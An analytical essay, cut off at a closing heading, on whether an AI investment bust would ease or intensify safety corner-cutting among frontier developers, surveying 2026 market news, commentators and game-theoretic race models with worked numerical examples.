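# Would an AI investment bust ease the race between frontier developers?

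## What a bust would change, and the two views of its effect

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability. Training needs a great deal of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models), and much of the money for it comes from investors and lenders who expect to earn it back. An investment bust is a large, lasting fall in the money flowing into AI development. People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether to hope for one.

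A bust would affect safety mainly through the race between developers. Race dynamics are the pressure each developer feels to go faster because its rivals may get ahead. Madison Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that industry insiders think this race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. The usual fear is that a developer will cut corners, doing less testing, safety research or containment (keeping a model away from systems it could damage) than it would if it had no rivals.

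Suppose a company has a new model ready and has set aside four weeks for testers to look for ways to make it help with a cyberattack. A rival then announces a launch, so the managers cut the testing to ten days, release the model, and plan to fix the rest later. This is corner-cutting even if the model turns out fine, because without the rival the testers would have had their four weeks. Corner-cutting is hard for outsiders to observe because they can only guess how long the testing would have lasted without the rival. Safety work can also delay a model's training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the longest stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

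### Two kinds of bust

A fall in share prices can lead to a bust but is not itself one. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, lost 10% in one week of November 2026, its worst week since March 2020. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that by 25 November Anthropic's shares had traded as low as 11% below the price at which the company first sold them the week before. The people who bought the shares bore that loss, but Anthropic still had the cash it raised in the sale, which was $81.3 billion by UA.News' figure.

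Developers run into trouble when they next try to raise money. CNA reported fears that OpenAI would find it harder to raise funds, and the yield on some CoreWeave bonds had risen to almost 18%. CoreWeave rents out computing capacity for AI. If terms like these lasted for a year or two and spending on AI development fell, that would be a bust. At the end of November 2026, the slide had lasted less than two months.

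Busts also differ in what developers keep believing. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026), Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, described a common belief in the industry that the first company to create a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead of the rest. Rajan doubts this, but the developers' view is the one that matters for the race. In a funding bust, developers lose funding but still believe that the winner will gain enormously. In a belief bust, that belief weakens, perhaps because the models have performed worse than expected.

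The news behind the slide of November 2026 mostly concerned funding. NHPR listed a rise in US interest rates, election wins by Democrats who had promised tougher regulation and a slower build-out of data centres, and the resignation of the chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Investors also doubted their returns. But a developer who thought in September that winning the race would be worth trillions learned little from this about what a winning model could do.

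*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post apparently from late 2025, argues instead that a bust would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, is further off. If large language models (the kind behind chatbots) were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble to burst. This inference is shaky because, as the post itself notes, the technology could transform the economy while its makers fail to profit, since competitors can cheaply run open models that trail the best ones by months. A bust would then show that selling AI is a poor business, but much less about what the models can do.

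Developers can still believe in AI after investors stop expecting a profit from it. Rajan suspects that the heads of the leading companies do not trust one another with the power that very capable AI would bring, and that each thinks only he or she would handle it well. Someone with that motive would keep racing for as long as the money lasted.

### Prize, stake and runway

A bust could alter four things:

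1. the number of rivals, as companies fail, merge or leave the frontier;
2. the prize, which is what a developer gains by winning the race rather than losing it;
3. the money each developer has for training, staff and testing;
4. how near each developer is to failure.

The number of developers and the money each one has need not move together. A reader who commented on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected survivors such as Google to be able to choose among the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data-centre sites, which would leave fewer but stronger rivals. The same money might also buy more compute. A reader of Remmelt's *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) pointed out that developers can cut training budgets at short notice, whereas data centres need years of use to recover their costs, so a slowdown would leave a glut of cheap compute and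 hurt cloud providers most. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a formal model, treats the number of companies and the money each one has separately, because the two can push risk in different directions.

The effect also depends on which rivals drop out. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term if the bubble bursts. An American developer might then have fewer competitors at home but face stronger competition from China.

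A developer's stake is what it keeps whether or not it wins the race, but loses in a catastrophe. Suppose a company will be worth 100 if it wins and 40 if it loses, so its stake is 40 and its prize is 60. If it does all its safety tests, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it skips some, its chance rises to 60%, but it also runs a 5% risk of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. Suppose also that its rival stays careful and that the company counts only its own losses. The expected value of doing all the tests is 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The expected value of skipping some is 0.95 × (40 + 0.6 × 60) = 72.2, so the company skips some tests.

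| Situation | Worth if it wins | Worth if it loses | Prize | Stake | Expected worth, testing | Expected worth, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 72.2 |
| Winning is worth less | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 49.4 |
| Losing means near-ruin | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 52.5 | 58.9 |
| Both at once | 60 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

If only the value of winning falls, the company runs its tests. If losing comes to mean near-ruin, it gains almost three times as much from skipping them as it did before the bust (6.4 against 2.2). In the last row, the prize is smaller than before the bust, but the company still skips the tests because its stake has shrunk by a larger proportion. With these odds, the company gains from skipping whenever the prize is more than about seven-tenths of the stake. Other odds would change that threshold, but a fall in the prize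 alone does not determine whether a developer will skip its tests.

Runway is how long a company can operate before its money runs out. A company with $12 billion in the bank that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns has a one-year runway, and six extra weeks of testing use up an eighth of it. If a bust leaves the company with only four months of money, the same testing uses up more than a third. Its managers can extend the runway by training less, but they risk falling behind.

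### Would it ease the race or worsen it?

On the hopeful view, fewer rivals and a smaller prize would let developers take more care. A developer that pauses to test is less likely to be beaten to launch, and loses less if it is. Training also slows when money is short, so testers and regulators have longer to examine each generation of models. Rajan comes closest to arguing this. He thinks that if builders put up fewer data centres, investors will have to limit the compute used to develop models, which will give regulation time to catch up. He isn't worried about one company pulling far ahead, since he thinks others would follow within a month or two. But he is writing about a political pause on construction, which would constrain American developers more or less equally. A bust would probably hurt some of them much more than others.

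The pessimistic view starts from the companies that survive the first shock. A company running out of cash needs customers or new investors soon. Releasing a model may attract both, so delaying it for safety tests, which usually attract neither, could end the company. This view can also draw on Rajan, who says that enormous spending on training already puts pressure on AI companies to show revenue, "the sooner the better". He gives this as the reason Anthropic launched Ode, a joint venture that uses its engineers to push AI into businesses outside technology. A bust would increase the pressure by making investors less willing to cover the gap between spending and revenue.

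The Indian Express article *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet* suggests that developers may offer open-weight models in a bust to stay relevant. Its author, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, counts this as good news, but it also fits the pessimistic view. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Wider access may well be worth having, but a developer that published its weights for this reason might also be taking a risk that it would have refused in better times.

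Both views could be right about different companies in the same bust. Which view fits a developer depends largely on whether its managers still believe the race is worth winning and on how many months its cash will last.

### What commentators have argued

Writing about an AI crash and safety usually discusses how fast AI would progress afterwards and how politicians would react, and most of it is not about the race between developers.

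In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI risk, expected a crash to delay transformative AI modestly, since start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. He thought a halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to his own estimate of when it would arrive. He gave more space to the side effects. Donors to safety work held a lot of AI stock, and people who had warned loudly about AI would look like alarmists. In later replies to readers, he qualified his prediction of a delay. Share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies have steady revenues, though he conceded that debt was paying for more of the compute than before. Past investment had also "baked in" a lot of growth in compute, so a cut in investment might take a couple of years to slow that growth. If that is right, a bust would unfortunately shorten funding runways at once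 but slow the growth in compute only later.

Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, is more confident that progress would survive. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he argued that investors had bet on futures that cannot all come true. Some expected a few countries to host data centres for the whole world, and others expected every country to build its own. As it becomes clear which future is arriving, he argued, those who bet on the others will sell and nervous investors will follow. He expected the leading developers to survive with lower valuations and somewhat less compute and talent, because they depend least on any single future and because investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. If he is right, a bust would change little at the frontier. However, his confidence rests on commitments made in 2025. By November 2026, CNA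 was describing a build-out that relied increasingly on large sales of debt, and lenders can decline to lend again.

The commentators disagree about the political effect of a crash. Remmelt, who wants tight restrictions on AI companies, argued in April 2025 that a crash would be the time to win them, because executives short of funds would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign, and journalists and the public would turn on them. But Remmelt thought the people most worried about AI were not ready. They had taken advisory roles inside institutions, had few ties to other groups with grievances against the industry, and lacked training for confrontational protest. Leicht expected a crash to discredit safety policy, because the case for it relies on forecasts of rapid progress that a crash would seem to refute. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* raises the same concern and predicts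 that the public would dismiss talk of AGI risk as a sales pitch.

Events in late 2026 do not show which view is right. Governors and governors-elect in nine American states had promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, stalling 41% of the national pipeline, according to The Indian Express. But voters' hostility to data centres helped cause the fall in share prices, so we can infer little from it about how they would treat an industry that had already crashed.

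Of these writers, only Rajan deals directly with racing between developers. Todd and Leicht consider how quickly AI would advance and whom government would still listen to. Remmelt claims that weakened companies would be easier to restrain from outside, but does not consider whether weakness would also tempt them to rush. The dean's article in The Indian Express barely covers rivalry between developers, and Chatham House focuses on rivalry between countries.

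No bust of this kind among frontier developers is on record, so all the evidence about its effect on racing is indirect. A mathematical model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and which of them would reverse it if changed, but not whether the managers of OpenAI or Anthropic fit those assumptions. Laboratory experiments put real people into an artificial race and change one condition at a time, but the sums at stake are too small to bankrupt anyone. Statistical studies of other industries cover real companies that are short of money, but in industries where investigators can count accidents, and most of the harms people fear from AI can't be counted that way. Driverless cars are a closer match, since companies raced to deploy an AI technology and then saw their funding fall, but this is only one industry, and a failure on the road hurts a few people at a time. Evidence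 on the finances and conduct of AI developers covers the right companies, but under milder conditions than a bust would bring, and much of the public information comes from the companies themselves, which have good reason to appear careful.

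## Race models: the number of rivals and the gaps between them

Mathematical models of races towards a dangerous technology disagree about whether fewer rivals make a race safer. The hope that a bust would help rests partly on the idea that, with fewer developers in the race, each should feel less pressure to hurry. In some models an extra rival nearly always adds danger, but in another, two rivals can be more dangerous than five. Many models cannot test the effect of losing rivals because they fix the number in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players.

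### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) set out the model that much later work builds on. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because the other teams never finish their AIs. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

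A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse losing is than winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The prize is e and the stake is 1 − e, so the company in the earlier example, worth 100 if it won and 40 if it lost, has an enmity of 0.6.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams tend to be far apart, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins, but a team can gain a lot by skipping them when µ is small. They look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

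### What the teams know about each other

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. Its AI also becomes riskier, but this hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. So the more rivals a team has, the less it expects to lose by lowering safety. In equilibrium, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

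If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. An extra rival makes any given team less careful, but it also makes the winner less likely to be a weak team, because the most capable team always wins. The extra rival raises the overall risk when µ is small and lowers it when µ is large enough.

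If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. More teams therefore always mean more risk in this case.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster. Putting an enmity of 0.5 into them gives these figures:

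| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

These are not forecasts, since nobody knows what µ is for AI, but they show that the exception is narrow. At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only if each team knows only its own capability and µ is above about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and a bust would cause some mergers on its own.

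A bust might also change what the survivors know. When a company fails, its researchers look for jobs at its rivals and bring a good idea of how far their old employer had got. If this moved two surviving teams from knowing only their own capability to knowing each other's too, the risk would rise from 4.7% to 12% when µ is 4, but fall from 56% to 42% when µ is 1.

### Which teams drop out

The table compares races whose teams are random draws. A bust wouldn't remove companies at random, and the weakest would probably go first.

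In a race between five teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an enmity of 0.5, and no secrets, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. It would prefer to be safer, but the runner-up would then overtake it. If the leader chose 0.8, its score would fall to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.5. Winning at that level is worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. When the leader stays at 0.6, the runner-up would have to lower its safety level to about 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth no more than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try.

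| What the bust does | Leader's lead | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The three weakest teams fail | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The runner-up fails | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| The three weakest fail and the runner-up hires their staff, rising to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The three weakest fail and the leader loses funding, falling to 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

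In this model, a bust that removes only distant laggards does not improve safety, even if it cuts the field from five teams to two. A bust that leaves two equally capable teams is the worst case, because the winner takes no precautions when the teams are exactly tied. The average risk also depends on which teams fail. When µ is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, going from five random teams to two random teams lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. If the three weakest of the five fail instead, the gap between the top two stays the same and the risk remains 67%. The usual summary of the model, that fewer teams mean less danger, therefore overstates how much a bust would help.

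Enmity matters as much as the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a proposal that developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. A loser usually minds less if some of the winnings go to a cause it values than if its rival keeps them all, so the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose companies pledge half of the winnings, and each thinks that giving money to the chosen causes is 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.6 to 0.96. When the companies are nearly equal, with a lead of 0.05, the same pledge raises safety only from 0.1 to 0.16.

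Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing a pledge to share the winnings, especially when the race is most dangerous, as long as the pledge binds only if everyone signs. A bust would not in itself make companies share. If it reduced the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, enmity would not change, and the leader would be no more careful than before. If it left the losers close to ruin, enmity would rise.

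### When any developer can cause the catastrophe

In the basic model, a developer that loses the race causes no harm, however careless it is. Polborn (2025) drops that assumption in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, N players each develop a version of the technology and choose x, which is higher the fewer restrictions they put on it. If any player's x reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe strikes them all. Otherwise, the players compete, and those with a higher x are more likely to win.

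Polborn sets the value of losing at 0, of a catastrophe at −1 and of winning at π (a variable here, not 3.14), so π is the prize divided by the stake. The parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours the player with the highest x. Everyone has about the same chance of winning when α is close to 0, while the player with the highest x is almost sure to win when α is very large.

All players end up choosing the same x, because a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. The player with the highest π sets the level of x, because it has the most to gain from raising it.

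To see where that player stops, suppose that all N have the same x and it considers raising its own by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each of those is worth π. Against this, everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. If raising x from 100 to 101 cuts the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, survival falls by 2%, so ε is 2. A catastrophe would cost the player 1, plus the π/N that it could expect from the contest. It holds back only if

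(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε.

The left-hand side measures the temptation to go further. Polborn also works through a simple case in which the probability of catastrophe rises linearly with x. A temptation of T then leads to catastrophe with probability T/(1 + T), unless x reaches its upper limit first. The values below follow from his formulas with α = 1 but are not his own.

| Players (N) | Prize ÷ stake (π) | Temptation | Chance of catastrophe in the simple case |
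|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 23% |

When π is 0.5, a bust that cuts the number of developers from five to two makes the remaining two more reckless. If the bust also halves π to 0.25, they become more careful than the original five were. When π is 3, a race between two developers is as safe as a race among five, and a race among three is the least safe. When π is above 3, two developers are safer than five.

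Polborn's proof that two is the worst number of players requires π to be at most 1. He considers this a mild condition, since a player with a π above 1 would accept a fifty-fifty gamble between winning and catastrophe rather than survive without the prize. This argument is persuasive if the catastrophe is human extinction and the player cares about it, but a company that counts only its own losses may be less cautious. The company in the earlier example has a π of 60/40, or 1.5, before the bust, and 95/5, or 19, after it if losing would nearly ruin the company. Two such companies with a π of 19 would face a temptation of 0.45, compared with 0.18 for five of them before the bust.

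A larger α raises the temptation however many players there are. At α = 30, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two players and 32% with five, even when each player's prize is only a tenth of their stake. Developers who think the first company to build a self-improving model will pull permanently ahead are in effect assuming a very high α. If α is high enough, everyone drops all restrictions and the number of players no longer matters.

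The temptation also depends on whether the most reckless developer survives. Suppose one of five developers has a π of 2 and the others each have 0.5. The temptation is then 0.23. If three developers fail, it falls to 0.10 if the reckless one is among them and rises to 0.25 if the reckless one survives.

These comparisons assume that players settle on the safest equilibrium available. There is always another equilibrium in which no player takes any care, because none would gain by taking care alone. Two companies might find it easier than five to agree on a safer equilibrium, which would be an argument for a smaller field.

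### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement is about what a team loses and gains by being careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, carelessness hurts a team only if that team wins. When nobody knows anyone's capability, a team wins half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four, so its expected loss from carelessness is much smaller in the larger field. In Polborn's model, a careless player can cause the catastrophe whether or not it would have won, so its expected loss barely falls as the field grows.

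The benefit of cutting safety also differs between the models. In the basic model with no information, a slight cut raises the chance of winning by the same amount against one rival as against four. In Polborn's model, a 1% rise in x adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of winning against one rival but only 0.16 against four (with α = 1), because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

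The assumptions that suit AI depend on the type of harm. If the danger is that the first vastly superhuman system escapes control, only the winner's precautions matter, as in the basic model. But criminals can misuse any capable system, and a system can escape from a badly secured laboratory whether or not its developer is ahead. Polborn's assumption fits those dangers better. Frontier developers probably pose both kinds of danger.

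*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly connects the two. It extends the basic model so that the loser's safety level also affects the chance of disaster. Both sides become less careful, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choice. Making everyone's safety matter is therefore not enough to make the players careful. Polborn's players hold back because the single most reckless choice determines the danger, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues use a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels. Their model has only two states, however, so it cannot show the effect of a third or fifth.

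How money is divided among developers may also matter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. This favours the hopeful view that a bust would ease the race.

### Developers that fall behind

A bust might leave one strong developer and a weaker rival that refuses to give up. In the basic model, such a wide lead lets the leader be careful, at least when everyone knows who is ahead. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, and real research involves luck.

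*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, models a race that a trailing player can win by taking a risk. Each of the two players has a level of knowledge about the technology, from 1 to 3, and may move up a level over time. In each period, a player can wait or deploy the technology. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build is risky, and deploying a version one level lower is much safer. At level 3, deployment is no longer dangerous.

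In one of their numerical examples, a player at level 1 that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. At level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance, so a laggard that catches up can compete just as well at far less risk. Whether it waits depends on its enmity and on how likely its inferior technology is to win. When both are high, it deploys at once despite the risk, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When either is fairly low, it holds back, and the tie is more dangerous. If either is very low, nobody takes any risk. These rankings also depend on other settings, such as the risks of deploying and the speed of research.

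This reverses part of the earlier lesson about a bust. In the basic model, two equals are the worst outcome, but Stafford and colleagues would worry more about a survivor that is behind and desperate but still has a chance. A survivor that is hopelessly behind is less of a problem because it gives up. The pattern is similar with three players, except that for middling values the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. Stafford and colleagues also suspect, but did not model, that adding players raises the risk because each has less hope of winning by waiting.

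*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly assumes that the leading state has room to pause and the trailing state is tempted to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence, as participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

A developer may race because it believes it is behind, even if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, when the American air force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to its 40. AI developers that hear less about their rivals after a bust could make the same mistake.

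*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the pattern it analyses, the follower always races. The leader races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. If a bust slowed the follower, the leader could pause for longer, giving safety research more time. If it slowed the leader instead, the follower would soon catch up and end the pause.

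### A longer race

A bust might also make the race longer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies how the length of a race affects how carefully companies develop AI. In its model, companies earn a little in every round from their existing AI products, and there is a large prize at the end. Companies that cut corners move faster and save the cost of safety work, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Companies tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

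Corner-cutting spreads when the race has 100 rounds to go, but careful work spreads when it has a million. An example using the paper's payoff formulas shows why. The final prize is 10,000, the market in each round is worth 4 and safety work costs 1 a round. Corner-cutters move 1.5 times as fast, but they have a 60% chance of ruin and, in any round, a 10% chance of being caught. Over 100 rounds, two careful companies earn an average of 51 a round each. Either could earn about 61 by cutting corners while the other stayed careful, so both cut corners and end up with about 31. Over a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to the average. Two careful companies then earn about 1.0 a round each, and either would earn only 0.87 by cutting corners.

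A longer race can favour safe conduct, but only if it is far longer. If a bust doubled this race to 200 rounds, a company facing a careful rival would still earn more by cutting corners than by taking care (31 against 26). Taking care becomes the better choice against such a rival only in races of more than 7,000 rounds. At this speed, a risk of ruin of about 78% or more makes care the better choice even in short races. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less corner-cutting in both short and long races when a few companies had many competitors and most had few.

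A bust would probably also shrink the market for AI products, which could undo the benefit of delay. A long race favours care only while careful companies can profit from their existing products. If the market in each round is worth 2 instead of 4, a careful company's half share only just covers the cost of its safety work. Over a million rounds it earns almost nothing, while a company that cuts corners against a careful rival earns 0.44 a round.

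## Race models: the size of the prize

The hopeful view of a bust also relies on the prize getting smaller. In most of the models below, a smaller prize slows the race only if it shrinks by a larger proportion than the stake. The same was true in the earlier example, where the company's temptation to skip its tests depended on the size of the prize relative to the stake.

### The price of a month's delay

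*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, examines how much safer the world must become before a developer will accept one more month of delay, an amount Gan calls the hurdle. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up every month and makes all later models safer. A slow developer therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches the most dangerous models.

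A catastrophe at any one of the N developers ruins them all. If there is none, each keeps its stake, B, and one also wins the prize, Π. The parameter κ sets how much finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning. In Gan's main scenario κ is 0.075, so a one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes. H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is how much H would fall if every developer took a month longer. If only one of three equal developers did, H would fall by a third of V.

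Suppose three developers are level, each with a stake of 1, and the prize is 3. Without a catastrophe, each can expect 1 + 3/3 = 2. Finishing a month sooner raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expects. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting everything a month sooner is worth another 0.25%. A developer that delays by a month therefore loses 2.75%, and it will accept the delay only if a third of V is at least that much. Its hurdle is 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%.

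For any number of equal developers, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize as a share of the total the developers would own if they all survived. (Polborn's π was the prize divided by one player's stake.) The first term, Nr, comes from impatience, and the second comes from the hope of taking the prize from a rival. Both grow with the number of developers, partly because one developer's delay then removes a smaller fraction of the danger.

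If all the developers had to follow a common rule, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25%. Nobody would fall behind by waiting, and a month's delay would remove the full V instead of a third of it. In this scenario, the race makes each developer demand 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the group would.

### Gan's scenarios

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
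|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing, π cut from 0.50 to 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The row for three racing developers is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates only how the other cases differ from it.

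The fall in π to 0.25 in the last row seems to support the hopeful view, but it requires the prize to shrink by two-thirds, from three times the stake to equal to it, while the stake stays unchanged. In Gan's model, halving κ has the same effect. Like Polborn's α, κ is high if an early lead settles the race, so a belief bust that made this seem less likely could do a lot of good even if AI remained just as valuable.

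Gan also runs the model with three racing developers who face a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would cut to 3.8%. In this case the racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and impatience makes up almost half of it. If finishing early did not improve anyone's odds of winning, the developers would still spend 5.2% of their compute on research, compared with 0.72% under the common rule. A smaller prize would slow developers less if AI is less dangerous.

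The benefit of losing a rival also depends on how the model assigns danger to developers. In the main version, Gan divides a fixed total danger among them, however many there are. He also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then highest with three developers, at 8.25%, and is 7.5% with either two or five. Total risk still rises with each developer added, at least from one to five, because a catastrophe can start at any of them.

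### Putting a bust through the formula

Gan's formula shows how a bust would change the hurdle, although he does not model one. The figures below start from his main scenario, with three developers and a prize of three times the stake. Where none of his cases has the same hurdle, the last column gives the range between the nearest two.

| What the bust does | π | Hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
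| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 8.25% | 75% |
| Halves the prize | 0.33 | 5.75% | 53–66% |
| Halves both the prize and the stake | 0.50 | 8.25% | 75% |
| Halves only the stake | 0.67 | 10.75% | 81% |
| Removes one developer | 0.60 | 5.0% | 53% |
| Triples the discount rate | 0.50 | 9.75% | 79–81% |

A bust that halved the value of every AI company, winners and losers alike, would not slow this race, because each developer would gain half as much by hurrying but also risk half as much. A funding bust could easily speed the race up, because it can shrink what developers stand to lose while leaving the prize as large as before.

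Developers with different stakes would respond differently to a bust. If three developers are again level and the prize is 3, one with a large business outside AI and a stake of 10 has a hurdle of about 2.1%. A start-up with a stake of 0.2 has a hurdle of about 13%. Even a severe bust might barely change the first company's behaviour, but the start-up would accept almost no delay.

Losing a rival can ease the race more than losing stake intensifies it. If one of the three developers fails and the stakes of the other two are halved, the hurdle is 6.1%, below 8.25%. Even if the survivors had no stake, it would be only 8.0%. But if each developer adds its own fixed danger, losing one rival and half the stake raises the hurdle to 9.2%. The two survivors then race harder than before, though the chance of catastrophe still falls to about 66% because one fewer developer can cause it.

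Costlier capital weakens the case that a bust would ease the race, and more so when AI is less dangerous. In the 25% scenario, halving the prize lowers the hurdle from 1.7% to 1.4%, while tripling the discount rate raises it to 3.2%. Gan's model probably exaggerates this problem because research in it costs no money. A higher discount rate only makes developers in the model impatient, but in a real bust it would also make it harder for them to pay for the next training run.

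A bust could also change how developers respond when one of them slows down. In the main scenario, if one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if everyone followed it. For small slowdowns, Gan shows that rivals follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake. With three developers, the threshold is three times the stake, which is the size of the prize in the main scenario. So if a bust halved the prize and one developer then slowed slightly, the other two would speed up.

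This is because a developer becomes more likely to win when a rival slows. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to be careful. But its odds also move closer to even, where an extra month of speed changes them most, which gives it a reason to hurry. A small prize weakens the reason to be careful. With only two developers, the prize threshold is zero, so a developer always slows when its rival does.

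Developers may also publish more of their work in a bust, as the dean in The Indian Express suggested. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. A struggling company that released its model's weights would fall far short of this, because its rivals could keep their research private, and it could keep its own private until the release.

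### Profits measured against the danger

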